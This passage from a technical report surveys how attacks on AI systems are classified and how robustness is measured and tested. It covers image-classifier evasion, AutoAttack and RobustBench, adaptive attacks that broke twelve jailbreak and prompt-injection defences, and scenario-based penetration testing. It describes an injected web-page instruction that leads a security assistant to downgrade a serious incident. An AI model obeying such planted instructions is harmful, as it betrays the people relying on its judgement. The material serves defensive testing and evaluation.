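| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Evasion | Evasion for a classifier, unclear for a generative model | Indirect prompt injection | Backdoor poisoning |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Adversarial example or model evasion | Adversarial example or model evasion | Not named, but arguably an input designed to cause a mistake | Data poisoning |
| MITRE ATLAS | Preparation of the pattern, then evasion | Preparation of the image, then evasion | Injection, then whatever the agent does next | Poisoning, then use of the trigger |
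| OWASP AI Exchange | Evasion | Evasion for a classifier | Prompt injection, or goal hijacking for an agent | Model poisoning |
| ETSI | Do | Do | Do, or reveal if the agent leaks data | Learn |

The schemes are most consistent on the sticker. The invisible change is harder to place because its NIST class depends on the target. It counts as evasion if it makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Using it to make a chatbot describe the sign that way is much the same attack, but the generative half of the index has no entry for evasion. "Prompt injection" fits badly because the image contains no instruction, and "misaligned outputs" describes the result more than the method.

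But evasion also occurs in generative systems. Testers may disguise an injected instruction with synonyms or unusual encoding to get it past a filter, which OWASP AI Exchange describes as essentially an evasion test of the filter. A single hidden paragraph can therefore be both an evasion attack on the filter and a prompt injection against the model.

The hidden instruction may also count as poisoning. CEN-CENELEC's definition of data poisoning includes manipulating data that a system uses during operation or retrieves from a document store. A page planted in a company's document store could meet both that definition and the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues discuss such documents under indirect injection. The label can affect the response to an incident. A company may have to retrain a model that was trained on poisoned data, but it may only have to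 delete a malicious page from its document store and check what the system did after reading it.

"Model poisoning" also has several meanings. Vassilev and colleagues use it for attacks through control of the model, while Article 15(5) uses it for tampering with pre-trained components. OWASP AI Exchange's list includes manipulated training data under the term. If a supplier says it has "tested for model poisoning", the customer can't tell whether anyone examined the training data.

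### What counts as a small perturbation

CEN-CENELEC issued the draft standard prEN 18282 for comment in May 2026, so its text may change. It defines an adversarial example as an "input that includes a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" and that causes significantly different, unwanted behaviour. Its example is artificial noise added to mislead image recognition.

The definition doesn't include a way to measure "small". Suppose a photograph of a stop sign has 10,000 pixels, and a sticker changes 400 of them by 0.8 each on a scale from 0 to 1. Invisible noise changes all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each. The sticker is the smaller perturbation by number of pixels changed (4% of the image compared with 100%), but it is 80 times larger by the largest change to any pixel and 16 times larger by straight-line distance (16 compared with 1). A manufacturer could reasonably argue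 either that the definition covers the sticker or that it doesn't.

An injected instruction fits even less well. An assessor might call twenty hidden words on a page of 2,000 a small perturbation, since they are only 1% of the text. But if the attacker writes the whole page, there is no original to compare it with. The definition allows the assessor to imagine a typical page instead, but the assessor would still have to decide how far an instruction to forward a contract departs from that page, which can't be measured by counting words.

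Documented attempts to deceive real systems often involve large changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. In another case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. These cases aren't a representative sample, but they are direct evidence that attackers don't limit themselves to small changes. The ID.me figure counts attempts, not successes, and the phishing sample leaves out pages that fooled the detector completely.

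The draft has broader wording that would cover these attacks. Its scope refers to inputs designed to make the model err, without any limit on size. It defines model evasion as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which would cover a conspicuous patch, and it defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately. A careful manufacturer could therefore read the draft as covering all four attacks in the table, but one that wanted to do less could point to the definition of an adversarial example and test only faint noise.

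The draft has detailed headings on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each item in the Article 15(5) list, followed by one undivided heading for threats to generative AI. An altered photograph that causes a chatbot to misdescribe it could belong under either part. If one team handles "adversarial attacks" on classifiers and another handles "generative AI" threats in text, each may assume the other has tested images.

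Deleting "small" from the draft's definition would remove much of the ambiguity. The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, with no limit on the size of the change. That definition is a little too loose, since a stop sign painted grey would qualify. The draft could leave limits to the threat model, which can specify that the sign must stay legible or that the attacker controls only one web page. "Modified" would still exclude a page written from scratch, so "crafted or chosen" would be better for a standard that must cover agents.

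### How a missing class becomes a missing test

A test plan usually starts from a list of threats. Testers write one or more scenarios for each threat, run them and report the results. If an attack isn't on the list, nobody writes a scenario for it, and the report that customers read doesn't list it as a gap.

A narrow definition can also leave an attack untested, even when the attack's name is on the list. Suppose a manufacturer tests a sign reader against "adversarial examples", which it defines as images altered by at most 0.03 per pixel. It runs projected gradient descent within that limit, and the model still recognises 90% of the signs. The result may be accurate, but the test doesn't cover stickers on signs, which can change pixels by more than the limit. An assessor who checks the report against the same definition will find a test for every required class and miss the omission too.

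Taxonomies also go out of date as systems change. The NIST index has no separate entry for an attack that plants an instruction in an agent's memory. A tester working from the index could put an instruction in a web page, see the agent ignore it and record a pass. If the agent has saved the instruction and follows it a week later, only a test that continues into later sessions will reveal the failure. The OWASP AI Exchange's agentic list would prompt a tester to look for this, but checklists can go out of date too. Vassilev and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a starting point and expect to revise it.

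Even a complete list of attack types can miss combinations. An extraction test might show that outsiders can make only a rough copy of a model, and a separate evasion test might show that the model resists a few hundred queries. Both results could look acceptable, yet the rough copy may be good enough to craft inputs that also work against the real model. ETSI acknowledges that a simple taxonomy doesn't easily express such composite attacks. Similarly, Vassilev and colleagues warn that when a model takes several kinds of input, defences designed for changes to one kind, such as images, are unlikely to withstand an attack on images and text at once.

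OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to report every threat category they haven't tested and to treat gaps in coverage as findings. This makes known omissions visible, but it can't reveal categories that no one has thought of. To look for those, a tester can start from the harm instead of the attack and ask, for example, how somebody could make a self-driving car miss a stop sign. The answers would include stickers, projected light and poisoned training data, regardless of how the standard classifies them. This approach depends more on the tester's imagination, so two testers may come up with very different attacks.

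## How resistance to attack is measured, and how the measurements fail

Testers usually report resistance to attack as one of two numbers. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may change each one within stated limits. For N test images xᵢ with correct classes yᵢ, a classifier C and a limit ε, it is

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

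The term in square brackets is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the formula takes the minimum, an image scores 1 only if the model is right about every version of it that the attacker is allowed to produce.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For M attempts,

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{attempt } j \text{ achieves the goal}\big]$$

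If a tester attacks each correctly classified image once and counts any wrong answer as a success, the measured robust accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy multiplied by (1 − attack success rate). A model that classifies 90% of images correctly, but misclassifies a third of those under attack, has a robust accuracy of 60%. Testers generally report the attack success rate for agents, which have no correct label to preserve.

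### Attacks give an upper bound, proofs a lower one

Testers can't compute a model's robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every allowed change, by trying all the changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of eight brightness steps up or down allows up to 17 settings for each, or up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of the picture. Testers instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A wrong answer proves that the model isn't robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because a better attack might succeed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

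The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran several attacks on one defended CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 89.48% under one gradient attack, 35.82% under an attack that used only queries, and 0% under a second gradient attack. The paper that proposed the defence had reported 31.4%.

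Testers can get a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy by counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose two attacks each defeat 40 of 100 images, 20 of them the same. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they give 40%, because only 40 images survive both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends this way of counting, since a real attacker would use whichever attack worked.

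One kind of verification program calculates the range of scores the network could produce across all allowed versions of an image. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest for every other class, this proves that no attack within the limit can succeed. Such calculations tend to overestimate the range, so the proof can fail even for an image that is safe. The share of images with a proof is therefore a lower bound on the share that are safe.

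Croce and Hein gave both a lower and an upper bound on the robust accuracy of one MNIST digit classifier. A proof showed that no change within an L∞ limit of 0.3 could fool the classifier on 93.32% of the test digits, and 93.96% survived their attacks. The true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, which differ by 64 digits in 10,000. Bounds this close are unusual, and most published figures for larger models come from attacks alone.

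### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues mentioned earlier, looks for the parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right]$$

The training program takes a batch of images, alters each one using projected gradient descent, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. It then uses the new parameters to alter the next batch, so each attack targets the current version of the model. With seven attack steps per image, each adjustment takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

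Training a model on a fixed set of attacks takes less computation than computing new attacks during training, but it is much less effective. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that only training with newly computed attacks has given image classifiers meaningful resistance, and only against the kind of attack used in training.

The program only approximates the inner maximum, so a model trained this way comes with no proof of robustness. It is considered robust because later attacks have not done much better. Croce and Hein lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 network only from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%. Several newer defences that were reported to be more robust ended up well below that.

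### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a guarantee. The program makes many copies of the image, adds independent random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and outputs the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, no change with an L2 norm smaller than

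$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and 2.33 for 99%. (This version assumes the worst case, in which every dissenting copy votes for the same rival class.)

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who changes the image moves the cloud without changing its shape. The attacker does best when the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement. If 99% of the cloud is on the correct side of such a boundary, the boundary is 2.33σ from the centre, so the attacker has to move the image at least that far before half the copies are classified differently.

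With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. If only 80% of the copies agree, it falls to 0.21. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a radius of 0.58 allows an even change of about 0.01 to each colour value, or less than three brightness steps. Turning a single pixel from black to white has an L2 norm of 1.73 (the square root of 3, for the three colour channels), which is outside the guarantee. The sticker in the previous section's example had a norm of 16. To certify against it with 99% agreement, the developer would need noise with a standard deviation of almost seven times the full brightness range, which would completely hide the picture.

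More noise gives a larger radius for the same level of agreement, but it also hides details that the classifier needs, so ordinary accuracy falls. The program also has to classify many copies for each decision, which could be too slow for a moving car. Because it estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was allowed large changes. However, a certificate stays valid within its radius even when somebody invents a new attack.

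### Defences that passed their authors' tests

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Athalye and colleagues hold that every proposed defence needs to be tested this way, because it should withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference whose developers claimed they resisted white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the model's gradients useless to standard attacks without removing its wrong answers. The researchers' adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

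Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences, published at leading conferences, whose developers had attempted such tests, and got around all of them. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The result is more worrying than the 2018 one because these developers knew what a good test required and had tried to carry it out.

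One reason for poor evaluations may be that researchers who break their own defence have nothing to publish. Croce and Hein blame the lack of a test that doesn't need adjusting for each defence. They found poor evaluations even in papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues.

### What AutoAttack standardised

In response, Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with large steps and automatically halve them when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and the fourth relies only on querying the model. An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks makes the model give a wrong answer.

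The two gradient attacks use different losses because the usual training loss can make a test fail without anyone intending it. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 does not change its answers, but raises its confidence in them so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. On one network with this problem, accuracy was 79.67% under the attack with the usual loss and 41.16% under the attack with the new one.

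"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" (2020) tested 49 models from recent papers with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, and the exception differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. One digit classifier fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. In nine further tests, on defences that use randomness, robust accuracy was always lower than reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

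AutoAttack's main advantage over an adaptive attack was that it produced these results without anyone having to study the 49 defences one by one. Any developer could now run the same test, and readers could compare the results. Croce and Hein nevertheless proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### The leaderboard and the cost in accuracy

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The best results below come from the tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with the leaderboard's software. The last column comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the leaderboard's 186 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design.

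| Images | Attacker's limit | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that model | Average accuracy lost by defended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 8.5 points |

A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. Under attacks within this limit, the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the pictures. An undefended network in the same table scores 94.78% on ordinary pictures and 0% under attack, so defences have made progress but are far from complete. Progress may also have slowed, since Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard.

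How much accuracy a defence appears to lose depends on which undefended model it is compared with. The best defended CIFAR-10 model is only about one point less accurate than that undefended network, but the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. The defended model makes over twelve times as many mistakes as those classifiers when nobody is attacking it. Bunzel's averages are a fairer measure of the accuracy lost to the training itself, though about half of them rely on figures for a similar design because none exist for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4 to 14 points.

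*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the RobustBench leaderboard can show both a defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack. The choice between these figures can change the ranking. Bunzel gives an AutoAttack score of 75.28% for the best CIFAR-10 version of *MeanSparse* (2024), a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network after training. That score would put it first, but the RobustBench tables give it 73.10%, in second place. The tables also list scores two to three points lower than Bunzel's in the other three categories. The lower scores may come from a stronger attack than AutoAttack, though neither source confirms this. Amini and colleagues had run their own adaptive attack on a smaller network and still found a significant gain from the method.

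RobustBench also generally excludes from its leaderboard defences that use randomness, run an optimisation while classifying or have gradients of zero, because these often make attacks harder without making the model much more resistant. It makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees. Croce and colleagues argue that with these restrictions a standard test is mostly accurate enough without adaptive attacks. This is compatible with what Tramèr and colleagues found, because the thirteen defences they examined did not have to meet these restrictions. But it means the leaderboard's record of reliable measurement applies only to the kinds of model it admits.

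### Which changes should the attacker be allowed?

The limit of 8/255 is a convention. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that this limit is unrealistically high, because AutoAttack alters the pictures so much that simple detectors catch almost all of them. This objection holds only if the product includes a detector and the attacker does not try to fool it. Nasr and colleagues point out that attackers have fooled image classifiers and their detectors at the same time.

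A more serious problem is that resistance to one kind of change is a poor guide to resistance to another. In the RobustBench tables, a network by Carmon and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 59.53% at the L∞ limit of 8/255. *Mind the box* (2021) tested what appears to be the same network under an L1 limit of 12 and found a robust accuracy of 8.3%. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so this limit would allow an attacker to turn four pixels from black to white. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a larger comparison by Dai and colleagues, which tested 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In that comparison, accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

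Training a model against one threat can make it worse at handling another. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained to resist small L∞ changes classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Such training helps on average across all the types of image damage in the collection that includes this fog, so fog is a worse case than average, but a car's camera will encounter it.

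Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that there is no scientific consensus on a norm-based threat model for autonomous vehicles. Of the norms described earlier, L0 comes closest to describing graffiti. Lidar needs different measures because the attacker has to add a consistent object to a cloud of points. The researchers mention measures that imitate human perception as another option for images, and they advise auditors to choose a norm that suits the task and to document the choice.

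A threat model can instead describe the attack in physical terms, as clause B does by requiring the sign to stay legible. This is closer to the real threat, but it rules out the proofs and most of the standard attack software, because they require a limit that a program can calculate.

Like Carlini and colleagues, Fernández Llorca and colleagues want testers to have white-box access. A carmaker would therefore have to give its model in confidence to a trustworthy independent body.

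### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models has repeated much of this history. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some of the original tests used fixed lists of known attacks, and others used general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, including automated searches that revise the attack text after each response, and a competition with more than 500 participants.

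| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attack examples | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
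| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Several of these defences had done much better in earlier tests. The fixed attacks in a standard set of agent tasks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. A search that ignored how MELON worked succeeded about three times in four, and one that used full knowledge of it overcame most of the remaining protection.

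Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. An amateur with little time would do worse, and the researchers accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, and those procedures differed, so these percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They also used models from 2025 or earlier, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of the newer models described above resist injection much better.

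Automated attacks measure resistance less reliably for language models than for image classifiers. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants together succeeded in all of them. A tester who relied on the search alone would have recorded almost a third of those scenarios as safe. Tests can also count failed attacks as successes, because testers often use another model to judge whether an attack has worked, and an attack program can learn to fool the judge instead of the target. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

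### What a shared test can establish

Shared tests have been very good at exposing weak claims, because one successful attack within the stated limits refutes a claim of resistance, no matter who designed the attack or how old it is. Before AutoAttack, each research group chose its own attacks and settings, so readers could hardly tell a strong defence from a badly tested one.

Passing such a test is much weaker evidence, because the next attacker may do something the test doesn't include. How much weaker depends on what the test holds fixed. AutoAttack fixes a search procedure and computes new altered images for every model, so a model can't pass by memorising particular images. A list of known prompt injections fixes the inputs themselves, so a developer can train on that list or on similar text, and the result may then show only that the model recognises old attacks. Nasr and colleagues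 found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public lists were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Even a fixed search procedure becomes less informative once developers design their models around it. Croce and colleagues anticipated this, so they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, particularly where AutoAttack flags a result as suspicious. They can also reject designs that their attacks measure badly, but an assessor of commercial products usually has to test whatever defence the manufacturer has built.

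## How a scenario-based security test is built and run

To run AutoAttack, a tester needs little more than a classifier and a limit on how much each image may change. To test a complete product, such as a car or an e-mail assistant, the tester also has to decide who the attacker is, which parts of the system the attacker can reach and what counts as a failure.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) describes six steps for a scenario-based test. The tester states the system's objectives, finds the behaviour that affects them, lists the ways an attacker could influence that behaviour, defines failure, runs the scenarios and reports the evidence. The paper's main example is an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where a company's staff watch for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, recommends a severity rating for each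 one and can start prepared responses. An attacker plants an instruction in content that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident instead of passing it to a human analyst.

### Deciding what counts as failure

In an ordinary penetration test, hired testers try to break into a system and typically show success by obtaining a password, a restricted file or control of a server. The attacker in the example needs none of these, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues define success by the AI system's behaviour. An attack succeeds if an attacker with stated and realistic abilities makes the system violate one of its operational objectives, the outcomes it exists to preserve.

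An objective has to be specific enough to test. A tester can check "The assistant must not downgrade or close a high-severity incident without an analyst's confirmation" against the record of any incident, but "The assistant should be reliable" is too vague to check.

The tester then traces how the model's output leads to the outcome. Suppose the model wrongly rates an incident "low", but a fixed rule sends every incident involving an administrator's account to an analyst anyway. For those accounts, the wrong rating does no harm. But a summary can do harm even if every sentence in it is accurate, by leaving out the detail that would have made the analyst look closer. Someone who tested only the model's ratings would record a failure in the first case and miss the problem in the second.

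### Choosing the attacker

Allahbakhsh and colleagues insist that the attack match the attacker's access. Changing the model's parameters is a fair scenario if the attacker has broken into the company's model storage, but not if they are an ordinary outside user. A member of the public may be able to publish a web page that the assistant will read, an employee may be able to edit the company's own documents, and a supplier may be able to alter a component. If the system uses a camera, the attacker may be able to change signs, objects or lighting.

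*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates part of this choice. The system's owner picks one attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and answers a questionnaire about how easily that attacker could, for instance, alter the model's inputs. The program combines the answers with success rates from published studies and ranks the attacks by risk. An owner who knows little about adversarial inputs can start from this ranking. But published success rates poorly predicted the results when Wang and colleagues tried attacks on real cars, so a low rank is a weak reason to leave an attack out of the test.

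### Writing the scenario and setting its parameters

Allahbakhsh and colleagues list six things that a test case should specify. The entries on the right are an illustration.

| Item | Illustration for the security assistant |
|---|---|
| Attacker's capability | Can publish a web page but has no account at the company |
| Initial state | One high-severity incident is open, and the assistant can search the web and change ratings |
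| Manipulation | The page tells AI tools to rate the incident "low" |
| Expected effect | The assistant follows the page as an instruction |
| Observed behaviour | What the assistant wrote and did, from its logs |
| Objective violation | The rating fell without an analyst's confirmation |

The manipulation may come from a past incident, a catalogue such as ETSI's list of test techniques, or the tester's own ideas. The instruction could have five wordings and appear in three places on the page, and the incident could be one of four types, which makes 60 versions of the scenario. The tester has to fix these details before running any version. The model version, its settings and the assistant's permissions also affect the result. If the tester records only "prompt injection through a web page", nobody else can repeat the test.

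### Running it often enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a page may mislead the assistant on one run and not on the next. Rearranging the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the number of independent runs, n, that a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when the attack works with probability p:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

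To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, a tester needs 59 runs if the attack works 5% of the time and 299 if it works 1% of the time. Twenty runs without a success are still compatible with a success rate of almost 14%. If the attack works in 3 of 60 runs, the measured rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 14%. ISO/IEC's draft standard *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) covers statistical methods for testing robustness.

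Allahbakhsh and colleagues let the number of runs depend on how much the behaviour varies and how much harm a failure would do. Running all 60 versions 299 times each would take 17,940 runs. At 30 seconds a run, one computer would finish in a little over six days. If each run were a five-minute drive past a road sign, the same programme would take about 1,500 hours, which is one reason car testers rely heavily on simulation.

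Random behaviour is hard to reconcile with established certification practice. Common Criteria (2022), the methodology of an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, requires evaluators to document a penetration test so that another evaluator can repeat it. The overall result should be identical, though details such as the date may differ. With a language model, a second evaluator can expect at best a similar success rate, and must run the test enough times to tell whether the two rates are similar.

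### Judging and reporting

Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five possible results. If the assistant lowers the rating in 40 of 60 runs, the testers have confirmed a penetration. If it does so only when the company has given it unusually broad permissions, the penetration is conditional. If the assistant repeats the page's claims in its summary but leaves the rating unchanged, it shows "behavioural susceptibility", which is a reason to test further or reduce the assistant's authority. A wrong rating that no attacker could have caused is an ordinary quality problem. If nothing goes wrong, the testers can report only that these scenarios did not succeed under the stated assumptions.

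Somebody has to set the acceptance criterion before the test, because the categories don't specify how many successes are too many. Without one, two laboratories could follow all six steps, both see 3 successes in 60 runs and disagree about whether the assistant passes. Ideally, the criterion uses the confidence interval and not just the measured rate. A rule that allowed a measured rate of up to 5% would pass this assistant, although its true rate could well be twice that.

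The report should let a reader follow the whole path from the attacker's access to the harm. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want it to include the items in the test case, along with the number of trials, the success rate, the exact conditions, the practical impact and a remedy. The remedy may lie outside the model. For example, a company could stop the assistant from changing ratings on its own. The researchers support the method with a worked example, not with results from deployed systems, so it is unclear how consistently different teams would apply it.

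### Driving: from a sentence to a single run

Engineers who test automated vehicles have the most systematic way of setting parameters. PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, described driving situations at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead on a motorway". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range. A concrete scenario gives each quantity one value, so that testers can run it in a simulator or on a track. ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, uses the same kind of refinement.

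Suppose the logical scenario lets the tested car's speed vary from 60 to 130 km/h, the gap from 5 to 50 metres and the difference in speed from 0 to 40 km/h. One concrete scenario has the car at 110 km/h, a gap of 12 metres and a difference of 20 km/h. If neither driver reacts, the cars collide after about 2.2 seconds. Varying each quantity in steps of five gives 15 × 10 × 9 = 1,350 concrete scenarios, and adding four kinds of weather and three kinds of lighting raises the number to 16,200.

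Engineers can use recordings of real traffic to see how often each combination occurs and concentrate on those that are both plausible and dangerous. Someone testing an attack has no such data on how often an attacker will choose a given sticker, so they have to search the ranges for the worst case. ISO 34502 excludes cybersecurity, so a manufacturer can use its levels of detail but has to find the attack scenarios elsewhere.

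Existing vehicle tests can miss weaknesses to adversarial inputs. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how UN rules regulate automated functions as specific scenarios, such as emergency braking and lane keeping. In the centre's experiment, a sticker on a stop sign made a recognition system classify the sign as "end of speed limit". A car could pass braking and lane-keeping tests and still have that weakness.

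### Finance: scenarios from intelligence

Under TIBER-EU, a framework for testing the security of banks in the EU that the European Central Bank published in 2018, specialists study which criminal groups or states are likely to attack a particular bank, what they want and how they work. The specialists use this research to write a few attack scenarios. Testers then spend weeks attacking the bank's live systems with the same methods, while most of the bank's defenders don't know that a test is under way. Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attack together. The test produces a list of weaknesses rather than a pass or fail grade, and the bank uses the list to plan its repairs.

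This approach keeps testers from spending time on attacks that no one would bother to carry out, but it also makes the scenarios depend on what investigators have noticed. Intelligence would support testing hidden instructions against an agent that reads security logs, since Check Point has described such an attack. It would give little reason to test a car against stickers. Researchers have fooled production cars this way, but there appears to be no documented malicious case. EU rules from 2025 on this kind of test partly address the problem. They require at least three scenarios, one of which may portray a threat that nobody has observed yet.

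### Certification: rating the effort

Common Criteria evaluators decide which attacks matter by how much effort each one takes. They search public sources, including research papers, for ways the product might fail. In more demanding evaluations, they also study the developer's design documents to come up with their own ideas. They test the plausible attacks and can rate each one's attack potential by adding up points for five factors: the time needed, the attacker's expertise, the knowledge of the product needed, the window of opportunity (how much access the attacker needs) and the equipment.

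The chosen level of assurance then sets the maximum attacker strength that the certificate covers. At a level called AVA_VAN.4, for example, Common Criteria does not expect evaluators to look for attacks that need more than "Moderate" attack potential. If they find one anyway, they report it as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass.

### ISO/IEC 25959

ISO/IEC 25959 is a current project to adapt this scoring to deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition. ISO/IEC's original proposal, *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, describes a planned table for uses such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance.

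The proposers begin with the search of public sources. They counted about 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a common flaw in ordinary software. Another 613 had "poisoning attacks" in the title, and 568 had "deep learning privacy". An evaluator who spent one hour on each of the 2,750 papers would need about 69 working weeks, whereas a simple evaluation should take a few months. The comparison with buffer overflows is a little unfair, because people report most of them in vulnerability databases, not papers, but the amount of reading is a real obstacle.

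A laboratory could skip every paper whose attack takes more effort than the chosen level covers, but the proposers see two faults in the general table that make this difficult. The table has to suit every kind of IT product, so it has no entries for what attack papers report, such as white-box or black-box access, GPU time, the number of queries and how visible the change is. It also has four levels of attack potential, while the EU's Cybersecurity Act has three levels of assurance (basic, substantial and high). The smart-card industry has already written its own adapted tables, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adapts the table for another type of product.

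The proposal describes three cases. When the risk is low, as in personal image recognition with no security role, the laboratory would consider black-box attackers who know little about deep learning. It would leave out attacks that require training a model, although many papers use them.

The example of significant risk is an automated checkout that recognises products by camera. A shopper might stick a patch on an item so the system overlooks it or mistakes it for something cheaper. The laboratory would concentrate on attacks that researchers have demonstrated with physical objects and spend little time on faint changes to image files.

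When the risk is high, as in object detection for self-driving cars, the laboratory would assume that the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the details of its defences. It would look for attacks that have beaten similar defences. It would also rework promising digital attacks so that they still work when the viewing angle, patch position or lighting changes.

These filters would save a great deal of reading, but the one for low risk might lead a laboratory to overlook an attack that anyone could copy. A laboratory might dismiss the paper because training a model to produce a patch takes skill, even though printing a patch that somebody else has published takes none.

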